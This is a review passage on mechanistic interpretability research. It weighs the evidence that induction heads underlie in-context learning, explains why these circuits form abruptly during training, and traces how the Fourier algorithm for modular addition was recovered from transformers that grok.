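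In one task, models had to learn from examples to label letter sequences like X H X H "Foo" and random ones "Bar". With ten examples, Llama-3-8B got 91.3% right. Removing the 1% of heads that behaved most like induction heads, about ten out of 1,024, cut this to 59.7%, while removing random heads cut it only to 85.9%. Removing the top 3% left accuracy at 51.5%, barely better than guessing. The effect was smaller in InternLM2-20B, where removing the top 1% cut accuracy from 88.1% to 73.4%. On most ordinary language tasks, removing these heads also reduced the benefit of the examples much more than removing random heads did.

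Crosbie and Shutova then left the heads in place and only stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. In the letter task, this reduced Llama's accuracy to 65.3%, almost as large a drop as removing the heads caused. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that, in a model that handles both speech and text, removing prefix-matching heads hurt in-context learning far more than removing random heads.

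Yin and Steinhardt dispute what such ablations show, because removing heads with high induction (prefix-matching) scores may also remove some function vector heads, which carry a compact encoding of the task. To find function vector heads, they gave a model examples with shuffled labels, replaced one head's output with its average output on correctly labelled examples, and measured how far this restored the right answer. Few heads ranked in the top 2% for both induction and function vectors, but the typical function vector head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads.

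When Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads, as in the earlier study. They then repeated the ablation but kept the top 2% of function vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

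This is a strong objection to any ablation that selects heads by prefix matching alone, but it doesn't completely settle the dispute. Yin and Steinhardt tested neither of the two models that Crosbie and Shutova used, and their natural-language tasks may depend less on matching than letter sequences with meaningless labels do. The blocked-attention experiment is harder to dismiss because it disables a specific pattern of attention rather than whole heads. In the letter tasks, however, the blocked tokens were labels, colons and line breaks, so blocking them might impair any head that reads the labels in the examples, including one that encodes the task.

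Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same division in three models of up to 3 billion parameters. One was a standard model, one gained layers during training and one reused some of its layers. In all three, removing function vector heads hurt few-shot learning more than removing induction heads did, but reduced the in-context learning score less.

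Their measurements at each position help to explain the difference. The loss added by removing function vector heads levels off early in the text, while the loss added by removing induction heads keeps growing. The in-context learning score subtracts an early loss from a late one, so an ablation that adds 0.3 nats at both the 50th and the 500th token leaves it unchanged. In the standard model, function vector heads remained the more important kind even for late tokens, but the score largely fails to reflect this.

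The original claim holds up best for the quantity Olsson and colleagues measured, the fall in loss between early and late tokens. Induction heads produce most of this fall in small models without MLP layers and contribute to it in larger ones. Barez and colleagues likewise confine the causal finding to the attention-only model and describe the mechanism in larger models as more complex. For few-shot learning, the best-controlled ablations suggest that function vector heads matter more than induction heads, especially in models with more than a billion parameters.

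### Could induction heads still be a necessary first step?

Even if a finished model relies on function vector heads for few-shot learning, it may have needed induction heads to develop them. Yin and Steinhardt studied the training of seven models from Pythia, a family of open models with public checkpoints. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function vector heads first behaved as induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. Few-shot accuracy began to rise about when induction heads appeared, then climbed gradually.

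They speculate that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps the network learn the more effective function vector mechanism. Another possibility is that the heads perform both functions at once, and their induction scores fall as the function vector mechanism takes up more of their attention. They consider this less likely, because function vector heads with low induction scores also matter for few-shot accuracy. The order of events alone doesn't establish either explanation, and eight checkpoints record that order only coarsely. They suggested testing the explanations by suppressing induction heads during training.

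Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, came close to doing this. They trained a billion-parameter model on ordinary text but left out of the loss every token that completed a repeated pair. If "Mrs Dursley" had already appeared, the model's prediction of "D" after a later "Mrs" did not count toward the loss, although the token stayed in the input. This excluded 31.7% of the training tokens from the loss. A control run excluded the same number at random.

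After 5,000 steps, an ordinary model continued a repeated random sequence with 93.7% accuracy and the control did so with 93.5%. The model with no reward for copying reached 13.3%. By the end of training, that model's in-context learning score had worsened instead of suddenly improving, and only one of its 128 heads had ever scored above 80% for prefix matching, compared with 12 in the ordinary model.

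The model trained without a reward for copying still learned few-shot tasks. Şahin and colleagues tested it on 34 tasks that normally call for more than copying, such as giving the capital of Egypt after seeing the capitals of Greece and China. It averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. Some tasks have few possible answers, so the right one may appear among the examples by chance. When the researchers kept the right answer out of the examples, the model without a reward for copying scored 22.1%, against 15.1% for the ordinary model, and both acquired the ability to do few-shot tasks at about the same time.

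When they also recalculated the in-context learning score using only tokens that copying couldn't predict, the sudden gain disappeared even in the ordinary model. The phase change is therefore mainly a gain in copying. It looks like a general gain in using context because so much of the training data is repeated text.

Function vector heads still formed in the model that was not rewarded for copying, and few-shot learning still depended on them. This counts against the idea that a sudden, large-scale appearance of induction heads must come first. Induction heads could still play a smaller role, because one strong prefix-matching head did develop gradually, and the method weakened induction without eliminating it. The main comparison uses one run of each kind, though two further seeds and a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends. Accuracy was also low on many tasks,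 so the models may have been too weak to show whether harder kinds of few-shot learning depend on induction heads.

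## Why do induction heads form suddenly?

An induction circuit needs both a previous-token head and an induction head, but neither seems to lower the loss without the other. Why, then, would gradient descent build either one?

In ordinary text, the previous token helps a little in predicting the next one, so a previous-token head could form for that reason and the induction head could form later. But small transformers also form induction circuits on artificial data that pairs items with labels at random, where a previous-token head can't form for that reason.

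Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum suggested in 2022 that training starts from weak versions of both parts of the circuit. An untrained head in the first layer spreads its attention over all earlier tokens, so its output contains a faint trace of the previous token. A second-layer head that happens to use this trace lowers the loss slightly. Strengthening the trace then lowers the loss too, which makes the second head more useful, and so on. Progress would be slow while both parts are weak and would speed up as they improve. They had little evidence to distinguish this conjecture from alternatives, such as the weights drifting randomly until they happen to form a working circuit.

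A small calculation shows why such a process would look sudden. Suppose that a circuit's two parts have strengths a and b, and that the circuit works only as well as their product:

L = ½(1 − ab)²

Gradient descent increases a at the rate b(1 − ab) and b at the rate a(1 − ab), so each hardly moves while the other is near zero. If both start at 0.01, the product ab takes about 3.5 units of time to reach a tenth of its final value, then only 2.2 more to reach nine tenths. If both start at 0.001, the first stage takes 5.8 units, but the second still takes 2.2. If b is fixed at 1, a grows fastest at the start and there is no plateau.

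### Supplying parts of the circuit in advance

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, used a three-part version of this calculation to plan an experiment. They trained two-layer transformers without MLP layers on a matching task. Each sequence contains two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again, whose label the model has to give. The labels change at random from one sequence to the next, so memorising them doesn't help. The model first learned to guess between the two labels it had just seen, and its accuracy stayed at 50% for a long time. Then induction heads formed and accuracy rose to 99.99%.

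The researchers next repeated the training with clamping, which means they fixed some of the circuit's computations from the first step to what a finished circuit would produce, and let the model learn the rest. The remaining part probably contains smaller parts that depend on one another if its loss still plateaus and then drops suddenly, but probably doesn't if its loss falls fastest at the start and then levels off.

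With nothing clamped, the phase change lasted about 200,000 training steps. Supplying perfect attention to the previous token left the shape of the loss curve much the same. Supplying everything the first layer does, including copying the earlier token forward, shortened the phase change to about 75,000 steps but didn't remove it. Waiting for the previous-token head was therefore only part of the explanation, because the second-layer head also had parts that depended on each other.

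When Singh and colleagues supplied everything needed to find the right label, so that the model only had to learn to copy it to the output, the loss fell smoothly. When they supplied the first layer and the copying, the model learned to match the query with the right key along a nearly smooth curve. They conclude that the phase change comes from the interaction of the first layer, the matching and the copying. Earlier work had mostly focused on matching and treated copying as easy.

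This division also explained why adding character classes or labels delayed the phase change. With the other parts clamped, extra classes slowed the matching but not the copying, and extra labels did the reverse. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder, though they didn't train any language models to check.

Clamping gives better evidence about causes than comparing checkpoints does, because it changes training itself. But it creates a situation that never arises in normal training, where one part is perfect before the others have started. The researchers also had to judge from the shape of a curve whether a part was simple enough or needed to be divided further.

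They did this clamping with only one second-layer head active. The full model had eight, several of which became induction heads. Removing the strongest from the trained full model lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, because the weaker ones could perform the task together. Any one of the eight could also learn the task alone if the researchers disabled the other seven throughout training, but the phase change then came later. Extra heads seem to speed up learning even when the trained model hardly needs them.

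### Where the first signal comes from

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) simplified the problem enough to analyze all of training mathematically. Their model reads N pairs of items and labels, then one of the items again, and has to produce its label. It has 28D² weights, where D is the number of entries in each item's vector. They proved that training moves these weights in only 19 independent directions, however large D is. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that every training step uses the entire data distribution, and that rotating the item, label or position vectors leaves this distribution unchanged.

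The researchers call the model's positions along these directions pseudo-parameters. In their experiments, only three of the 19 ended up large, and together those three make up an induction head. α makes each label attend to the item before it, β makes the final item attend to the label that has stored a matching item, and γ copies that label to the output. When the researchers trained only these three and kept the other 16 at zero, the loss fell in much the same way but slightly earlier.

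They then proved that the three emerge in the order γ, β, α, the reverse of the order in which the finished circuit uses them. Before training, each attention layer averages all the positions it can attend to. The second layer's average includes the correct label, so copying a little of that average to the output is better than outputting zero, and γ grows. Once γ is in place, attending more to the correct label lowers the loss. The first layer is still only averaging, but each label comes straight after its item, so the average at that label contains a trace of the item. The averages at later labels contain a weaker trace, and this difference makes β grow. The first layer then gets a strong training signal, and α grows quickly.

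Nanda and Lieberum had guessed much the same thing, that an untrained first layer already passes on enough information for the second to start learning. Muşat and colleagues proved it, but only for a model far simpler than any language model.

The proof also shows how long the process takes. A longer context dilutes the averages, so the signal for γ is proportional to 1/N and the signal for β to 1/N². The time until the complete head forms therefore grows as N², and doubling the number of pairs makes it about four times as long. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) reports a similar relationship from experiments on a recall task, where the length of the plateau grew as the 2.25 power of the number of pairs (nearly fivefold for each doubling) and as the 0.79 power of the vocabulary size.

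Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, also found that the second layer learns first in a simplified model, although their evidence from transformers was less clear. Attention scores can easily hide this order, because a head whose own weights are nearly finished still gets a low induction score if the first layer hasn't learned its part. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), a minimal benchmark for the same skill, the previous-token and induction scores both stay near their random level and then rise together, exactly when the loss drops, but the two parts could still have formed at different times.

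### Does a simpler solution help or get in the way?

Small models usually learn a cruder way of using the context before they learn induction. *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) examines what this first stage contributes. The task again consists of items and labels, with eight pairs in the context and 32 possible labels. The network has two attention layers and a classifier. It first learned slowly to pick one of the labels in the context, which raised accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. Then an induction head formed and accuracy jumped.

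Reddy condensed the network into three numbers. β measures attention to the previous token, α measures how strongly the query matches the stored item, and ξ measures how well the classifier recognises a label from its vector. (Muşat and colleagues call the first two α and β.) The advantage of the correct label over the other labels in the context is

z = ξ(e^y − 1) / (e^y + 2N), where y = αe^β / (e^β + N)

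All three numbers start at zero. While α is zero, changing β has no effect, because y stays at zero. While ξ is zero, changing α has no effect either. At first, only ξ can improve, and it does so because recognising labels helps the network rule out the 24 labels that aren't in the context. As ξ grows, the loss reaches what Reddy describes as a cliff, and α and β then increase rapidly. The drop is steep because the exponentials are nested. They come from the softmax function, which turns attention scores into weights.

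To remove the slow stage, Reddy put every possible label in the context exactly once, so that guessing a label from the context was no better than guessing from all labels. Only two of six runs then learned the in-context solution, and the other four settled slowly into a worse one. Guessing from the context had apparently been helping the model learn the in-context solution.

Edelman and colleagues found the opposite when they trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. Each sequence came from a new chain, usually with two or three symbols, so the model had to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself. At first it gave every symbol the same probability. Then it learned to predict from how often each symbol had appeared, and improved only slightly for a long time.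 The loss dropped suddenly a second time when the model started counting which symbols had followed earlier copies of the current one, a statistical version of induction. One-layer models never made this transition.

Edelman and colleagues found that a simpler solution, using counts of single symbols, delayed models from learning a better one, using pairs. When they changed the training data so that the single-symbol counts carried no information, the models learned to use pairs much faster, even as measured on the original kind of data.

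The two results may differ because a simpler solution helps when the final circuit can reuse it and delays learning when training has to undo it. In Reddy's network, picking labels from the context improves the classifier, which the induction head also needs. In the simplified model that Edelman and colleagues analysed, when the model counts single symbols, its first layer attends to the current symbol, but induction needs that layer to attend to the previous one. This explanation fits both analyses, but neither study tested it directly.

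Whether an induction head forms at all also depends on the data. Reddy's network could instead memorise which class has which label. It relied more on the context when there were many classes, when items of the same class varied more, and when several items of one class appeared together in a sequence. Language has rare words that cluster in particular passages, which should similarly favour induction.

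### A different circuit at each stage

Induction is enough when the answer appears in the context. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) studied a setting where induction isn't enough. They defined three tasks that label the same items differently, and gave the model four labelled examples from one of them. By default, the examples didn't include the item the model had to label, so it had to work out which task the examples came from.

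Accuracy rose in three steps, and the model used a different circuit at each. At first it ignored the examples and relied on memorised pairs, which gave 30–40% accuracy. It then attended to the labels in the examples but not to the items they belonged to, and reached about 75%. Finally, the first layer began to combine each item with its label, much as a previous-token head does, and accuracy reached 100%. When the model had only one task, accuracy rose in a single step.

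It may seem odd that labels without their items are any use. Suppose there are two tasks, so a given item has two possible labels, and that no label belongs to two items in the same task. If one of the two possible labels appears in the examples, it already belongs to another item, and the answer must be the other one. With four examples and K classes, this reasoning gives an accuracy of

1/2 + 2/(K − 1)

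which is 79% for eight classes and 56% for 32. Minegishi and colleagues trained models that could use only this circuit, and their accuracy matched the theory almost exactly. The intermediate stage was therefore a definite algorithm in its own right, and not just a half-built version of the final one.

When the researchers gave each layer two heads instead of one, the heads learned different circuits in parallel, and accuracy rose more smoothly, with much less visible steps. The attention patterns inside the model still changed abruptly. Language models have far more heads, so a smooth curve is poor evidence that nothing sudden is happening inside them.

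### Can one layer change suddenly?

Two layers depending on each other may not be the only cause of suddenness, because the previous-token step can appear abruptly even when a model has nothing else to learn. *Phase Transitions in Attention* trained a single attention layer to output the token before each position, giving it the right answers directly. Networks trained on fewer than about 300 sequences attended evenly to the whole context. Above that number, they switched abruptly to attending to the previous token.

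The theory in the same paper attributes the jump to softmax. In this theory, the model can either spread its attention evenly or attend to the previous token, and the second solution becomes better than the first once the amount of data passes a threshold. The best solution then switches directly from one to the other, without passing through a mixture. With linear attention, a simplified form without softmax, the copying pattern sharpened gradually.

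The jump occurs between separately trained networks as the amount of data increases, so it doesn't directly show how quickly one network changes during training. Still, it weakens the idea that coordination between layers is the only source of abruptness, and Reddy's cliff also depends on softmax. Both causes could easily operate together in a full induction circuit.

### Predicting when the heads will form

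The researchers behind the single-layer theory argue that such a jump gives no advance warning in anything an observer could measure. That doesn't rule out predicting it from the training set-up, and their own equations locate the threshold from the length of the sequences and the size of the vocabulary. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, managed something similar for models trained on ordinary web text. They varied the batch size B, the number of sequences in each update, and the context length C, the number of tokens in each sequence. Induction heads began to form after roughly

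574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

tokens of training. For batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, that is about 46 million tokens. The correlation between the formula and the observed timing was 0.986 across models of 50 million to 7 billion parameters. This flatters the formula a little, since the number of tokens is by definition the number of updates multiplied by B and C. Model size made no significant difference, which may be why Olsson and colleagues saw the phase change in the same window in models of such different sizes.

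Doubling the context length makes induction heads form after about 35% fewer updates, whereas in the N² result longer contexts delay them. Aoyama and colleagues point out that a longer context makes the right match harder to find but also puts more tokens and more repeated pairs into each update. The theoretical model behind the N² result already trains on the whole data distribution at every step, so the extra tokens don't help it and only the added difficulty affects when the heads form.

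The data also affect how sudden the change looks. When Aoyama and colleagues increased the share of passages with repeated token pairs, the heads began to form at about the same time, but their scores rose more steeply. In experiments on artificial text, heads formed only when repeats were both frequent enough and reliable enough. Reliability, which is how often B follows A again when A reappears, mattered more than twice as much as frequency.

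No particular stretch of text seems to set off the jump. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training examples most influenced induction heads and found them spread evenly over training, even though the induction scores rose sharply. Influential examples from before or after the jump worked just as well when the researchers moved them into the jump. The heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the examples during 100 steps of the jump.

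*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed three models with about a billion total or active parameters and found that most of the final induction heads appeared within about the first 1% of training. But some of the strongest heads that formed early later stopped doing induction. In OLMoE, the two strongest heads at formation had almost completely lost the induction pattern by the end of training. Someone who examines only the finished model would miss heads that helped produce the original jump.

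In 2022, Olsson and colleagues shifted when the phase change happens by smearing the keys. Singh and colleagues have since shifted it by supplying one part of the circuit at a time, but only on a small artificial task. For models trained on ordinary text, batch size and context length are enough to predict roughly when the heads will form, but not which part of the circuit delays their formation.

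## How was the algorithm found in a network that generalises late?

Researchers reported grokking before anyone knew the mechanism behind it. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in missing entries in arithmetic tables. Some networks got these entries right only long after they had fitted all their training data.

### Completing a table

Each table is laid out like a multiplication table, with the result of combining a and b in row a and column b. The OpenAI team used addition, division and other operations modulo 97, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 96, so 96 + 5 = 4. They also used tables for combining permutations of five objects. They trained each network on a random share of the entries and tested it on the rest, which they compare to solving a Sudoku. Every number was a separate token, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after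 4.

In the most striking run, a network trained on half of the division table reached near-perfect training accuracy within 1,000 steps. Test accuracy hardly moved until about step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to become close to perfect. In between, test loss rose for a long time before it began to fall. The researchers had turned off weight decay in this run to show how late generalisation can begin.

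The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. For permutations, when networks trained on 25–30% of the table, each cut of 1% in the training data raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With much larger shares, training and test accuracy rose almost together. Weight decay more than halved the data a network needed to generalise. On a few operations, such as x³ + xy² + y, networks never generalised within the training budget, even with 95% of the table.

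Power and colleagues also looked briefly inside the networks. The output layer has a list of weights for each possible answer, and they plotted these lists in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar items close together. In some networks trained on addition, the numbers formed a ring in which each step added 8. In a network trained on permutations, the points formed clusters that matched cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a subgroup divides a group. The plots showed that the networks had learned the structure of the mathematics, but not how they computed the answer from a and b.

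### A circle that appears with generalisation

*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022), by a group of physicists at MIT, then linked this kind of structure to generalisation. It starts with a simplified network that gives each number a vector, called its embedding, adds the two vectors and passes the sum to a decoder. Suppose this network has learned that 6 + 8 = 14 but has never been trained on 5 + 9. If the embeddings of 5 and 9 have the same sum as those of 6 and 8, the four embeddings form a parallelogram, and the decoder receives the same input for both pairs, so it has to answer 14 for 5 + 9 as well.

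For ordinary addition, evenly spaced points on a line produce all the useful parallelograms at once. The researchers could predict a network's accuracy on the whole table fairly well by counting the parallelograms in its embeddings. For modular addition, the simplified network arranged the numbers in a circle.

They also trained a transformer on addition modulo 53 and plotted its embeddings along the two directions in which they varied most. The plot showed no structure when the network had fitted its training data but still failed on everything else, but once the network generalised perfectly, the numbers lay on a circle. The early plot could have missed some structure, since the researchers acknowledge that no method of reducing the data to fewer dimensions is sure to find it. When they projected the untrained embeddings onto the axes from the end of training, part of the structure was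 already there.

A circle of embeddings shows where the network puts its inputs, but a mechanistic account also has to explain how the network combines two points on the circle to get a third. The researchers had built vector addition into the simplified network, but a transformer has to combine the numbers using its attention heads and MLP layer, and the plot doesn't show how.

### The network that Nanda and colleagues took apart

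In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) identified the algorithm that a transformer learned for addition modulo 113. Their main network had one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It reads three tokens (a, b and an equals sign) and gives a score, or logit, to each of the 113 possible answers.

There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and the researchers trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,830. They set weight decay to 1 and used the entire training set at every step, so each step was one epoch (a full pass through the training data). The network had memorised its training sums by about epoch 1,400. Its test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000, then rose to nearly 100%. Four more runs with other random seeds also generalised late, though not at exactly the same time.

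### Addition as rotation

The algorithm represents each number as a rotation. If a circle is divided into P equal steps, turning by a steps and then by b more gives a total turn of a + b steps. A full turn leads back to the starting point, so the final position gives the sum modulo P.

The network uses several versions of this circle. In version k, each step is k times as large, so the number a corresponds to the angle w_k a, where

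w_k = 2πk/P

The whole number k is called the frequency. For each frequency it uses, the network computes the answer in three stages.

The network first looks up the cosine and sine of each input's angle: cos(w_k a), sin(w_k a), cos(w_k b) and sin(w_k b). As Nanda pointed out in the AXRP interview, the embedding is a lookup table, so it only has to store 113 values of each wave, which is no harder than storing any other 113 values.

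Next it combines the two angles. Write α for w_k a and β for w_k b, so that α + β is w_k(a + b). Two identities from school trigonometry then give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

This is the hard stage, because the network has to multiply a number that depends on a by a number that depends on b, and a transformer mostly adds and rescales.

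Finally, for every possible answer c, it turns back by c steps and measures how close the result is to no rotation at all:

cos(w_k(a + b − c)) = cos(w_k(a + b)) cos(w_k c) + sin(w_k(a + b)) sin(w_k c)

The values cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c) don't depend on the input, so they can be fixed weights, and this stage needs only a matrix multiplication. Each cosine cos(w_k(a + b − c)) reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b modulo P. The network adds up these cosines over its frequencies and outputs the answer with the highest total.

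Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the right answer is 2. At frequency 1 each step is 360°/7, or about 51.4°. The number 5 has cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97, and 4 has cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. The identities give the sum a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of 0.97, which is the point at 102.9°, exactly two steps round the circle. The scores for each possible answer are then:

| Answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
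|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With frequency 1 alone, the correct answer, 2, gets a score of 1, and its neighbours, 1 and 3, each get 0.62. The other two frequencies also give 2 the top score, but each has a different pair of runners-up. When the network adds the scores from all three frequencies, the correct answer gets a total of 3 and every wrong answer gets −0.5.

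A single frequency separates the answers much less clearly when the circle has 113 steps. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112, one step short of a full turn. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two frequencies rules it out. An answer that is wrong by 16 scores 0.994 and 0.962 at these frequencies, but −0.65 at frequency 52. The network therefore needs only a few well-spread frequencies, not all 56.

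### Evidence from the weights and activations

Nanda and colleagues found waves throughout the trained network. Its embeddings consisted almost entirely of waves at six frequencies. The later parts of the network made significant use of only five of these (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which the researchers call the key frequencies. One attention head's weights, plotted for every pair of inputs, repeated at frequency 35, and one neuron's activations repeated at frequency 42.

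The algorithm should produce periodic patterns, but other methods of adding could produce them too. The researchers therefore examined the matrix that converts the 512 neurons' activations into the 113 logits. It could have used up to 113 independent directions, but a matrix using only ten, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, approximated it closely. The second stage should produce a multiple of cos(w_k(a + b)) or sin(w_k(a + b)) along each of these directions, and such a multiple accounted for between 93% and 98% of the variation in the neurons' activations along each one.

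The logits for every pair of inputs a and b and every possible answer c form a table of about 1.4 million entries. A sum of five cosines of the form cos(w_k(a + b − c)), with only their five weights fitted, explained 95% of the variance in the table.

Two of the four attention heads do part of the multiplication, one at frequency 35 and one at 52. At the equals sign, each of these heads splits attention between a and b, and the share on a depends on the cosines and sines of both numbers. The head then multiplies this share by a value that contains waves in a, which produces terms such as cos(w_k a) cos(w_k b) that are used in the identities. The other two heads mainly amplify the existing waves.

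The MLP neurons must supply the rest. Each neuron sets negative inputs to zero, and doing this to a sum of waves also creates products of those waves. In 433 of the 512 neurons, waves and products of waves at a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation. This part of the account is less complete than the others because the researchers fitted formulas to the neurons' activations rather than deriving them from the weights, and the other 79 neurons don't fit well.

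### Removing frequencies

A good fit doesn't show that the network relies on the waves, so Nanda and colleagues also removed parts of the computation:

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten wave directions in the neurons' output | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

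Without the ten directions, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability, which would produce a loss of ln 113, or about 4.73. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the logits also raised the loss considerably, but removing any other frequency did not. Keeping only the key frequencies made the network slightly better, presumably because the rest was mostly noise left over from memorising.

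The researchers also replaced the logits with their fitted sum of cosines, and the loss fell to 0.00000005. But the formula gives the right answer by itself, so the loss would be low even if the network worked differently. Removing directions is a better test because it leaves only what the network itself computed.

The same analysis worked on the four other runs, so the algorithm was not a fluke of one network. Each of these runs used three or four key frequencies, which differed from run to run. Removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing everything else lowered it.

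The researchers also varied the modulus, the number of layers and the amount of data, and concluded that every network that had weight decay and generalised used some version of the algorithm. The fit was sometimes much looser. The cosines explained only 64% of the variance in the logits of a network trained on 80% of the table, and 71–74% in three networks trained with light dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. A circle is also not always a sign of this exact method. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* notes that later researchers distinguished a "clock" from a "pizza" representation.

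### From periodic patterns to an algorithm

The order of discovery is fairly clear from the contributions statement in the paper by Nanda and colleagues. Early in the project, Tom Lieberum found that a one-layer transformer was enough to show grokking, even without layer normalisation (a rescaling step that makes weights harder to interpret). Lieberum also noticed the surprising periodicity inside this transformer. Neel Nanda then worked out the algorithm from the weights of the main network.

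The periodicity was a reason to use a discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Each of the 128 entries in the embedding vector has 113 values, one for each input from 0 to 112. Any 113 values can be written as a constant plus a cosine and a sine at each of 56 frequencies, so the transform doesn't add any structure of its own. The network's embedding table had almost all of its weight on six of these frequencies, which is very unlikely to happen by chance, since a random table would spread its weight over all 56.

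This rewriting turned a complicated pattern over 12,769 pairs of inputs into a short list of waves and products of waves. The output matrix used exactly the combinations of products that appear in the identities for cos(w_k(a + b)) and sin(w_k(a + b)), so anyone who recognised those identities could see what the network was computing.

Nobody on the project had guessed the algorithm and then gone looking for it. Nanda told AXRP that it took a week and a half of staring at the weights to see what the network was doing, and another week or two to refine the explanation. The answer looks easy in hindsight but was "emphatically not obvious in foresight". Finding it didn't depend on one person's lucky inspiration, since Nanda knew of a researcher at DeepMind who had come up with the same algorithm independently.

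Nanda also said the project's aim was to understand the trained network, and that an account of what happened during training then "just fell out". The researchers didn't need to compare checkpoints to find the algorithm.

It is less clear how much the earlier pictures helped. Power and colleagues published their ring in January 2022, Liu and colleagues' paper followed in May, and Nanda and Lieberum first described the algorithm in an online post that August. The ring was a strong hint that the network treated the numbers as points on a circle, but when Nanda describes the discovery in the interview, he talks about the weights.

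The algorithm does explain why neighbouring numbers on that ring differ by 8. At frequency 12, adding 8 to a number moves it 12 × 8 = 96 of the 97 equal steps around the circle, so it lands right next to where it started. Power and colleagues had probably plotted one of their network's key frequencies without knowing it.

### Writing the weights down by hand

In *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023), the physicist Gromov chose a network simple enough that he could first write down weights that solve modular addition, and then checked whether training finds similar ones. The paper cites Nanda and Lieberum's post, so it isn't an independent discovery, but it shows the multiplication much more clearly.

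The network has no attention, only one hidden layer whose neurons square their input. Neuron k receives a wave in each of the two numbers, n and m:

A = 2πkn/p + φ₁ and B = 2πkm/p + φ₂

Here p is the modulus, and the phases φ₁ and φ₂ shift each wave along. The neuron adds the two cosines and squares the result:

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)

The term cos(A + B) is a wave in n + m, which is what the network needs. Squaring does the multiplication but also produces four terms that are no use.

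The output layer removes the unwanted terms by interference. For each possible answer q, it multiplies the neuron's activation by another cosine, with a phase φ₃, and adds up the results over all the neurons. Gromov chose the phases at random, except that in each neuron they had to satisfy

φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃

Under this condition, the phases cancel in the term that depends on n + m − q, so that term peaks at the right answer in every neuron and the peaks add up. The other terms keep random phases and largely cancel across neurons. With more neurons, they cancel more completely, and the network comes closer to giving the right answer a positive score and every other answer zero.

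Gromov then trained networks of this kind from random weights. Once they generalised, their weights were periodic, and φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ was strongly concentrated around zero, as the formula requires. The trained networks reached perfect accuracy with fewer neurons than the handwritten solution, because training could find phases that cancel better than random ones.

This gives the Fourier account support that studying one trained transformer can't. It proves that weights of this form perform modular addition, and it shows that training a different architecture produces weights close to these. With more neurons, the handwritten weights also work when each neuron sets negative values to zero, as in the transformer, instead of squaring its input. Google PAIR, a research group at Google, also built a solution for addition modulo 67 with only five neurons.

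Gromov's solution uses every frequency, though, while the transformer uses a handful. Gromov also had no formula for multiplication or several more complicated operations, so the method explains only some of the tables on which networks grok.

### What grokking contributed

Grokking mattered most as a reason to study this network. Nanda told AXRP that the phenomenon was baffling, but that such a tiny model ought to be possible to reverse engineer. Addition doesn't require a transformer, and without the strange training curve, researchers probably wouldn't have spent weeks studying these weights. Eric Michaud, who worked on the study of circular embeddings, gave Quanta Magazine (2024) a more general reason for the interest when he compared grokking to a model organism for studying deep learning.

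Researchers found the algorithm by studying a fully trained network, without using the sudden change to decide where in training to look. Liu and colleagues did compare different points in training, and they saw a circle appear in the embeddings when the network generalised, which drew attention to the embeddings.

The late jump in test accuracy also provided little test of the algorithm. The evidence comes from the weights, the activations and the effects of removing frequencies. Nanda and colleagues also found that networks trained on 60% or more of the table generalised immediately and still used the Fourier algorithm. In the network trained on 70%, the cosines explained 99% of the variance in the logits, a better fit than in the better-known network that generalised late. A researcher could therefore have found the algorithm there without knowing about grokking.

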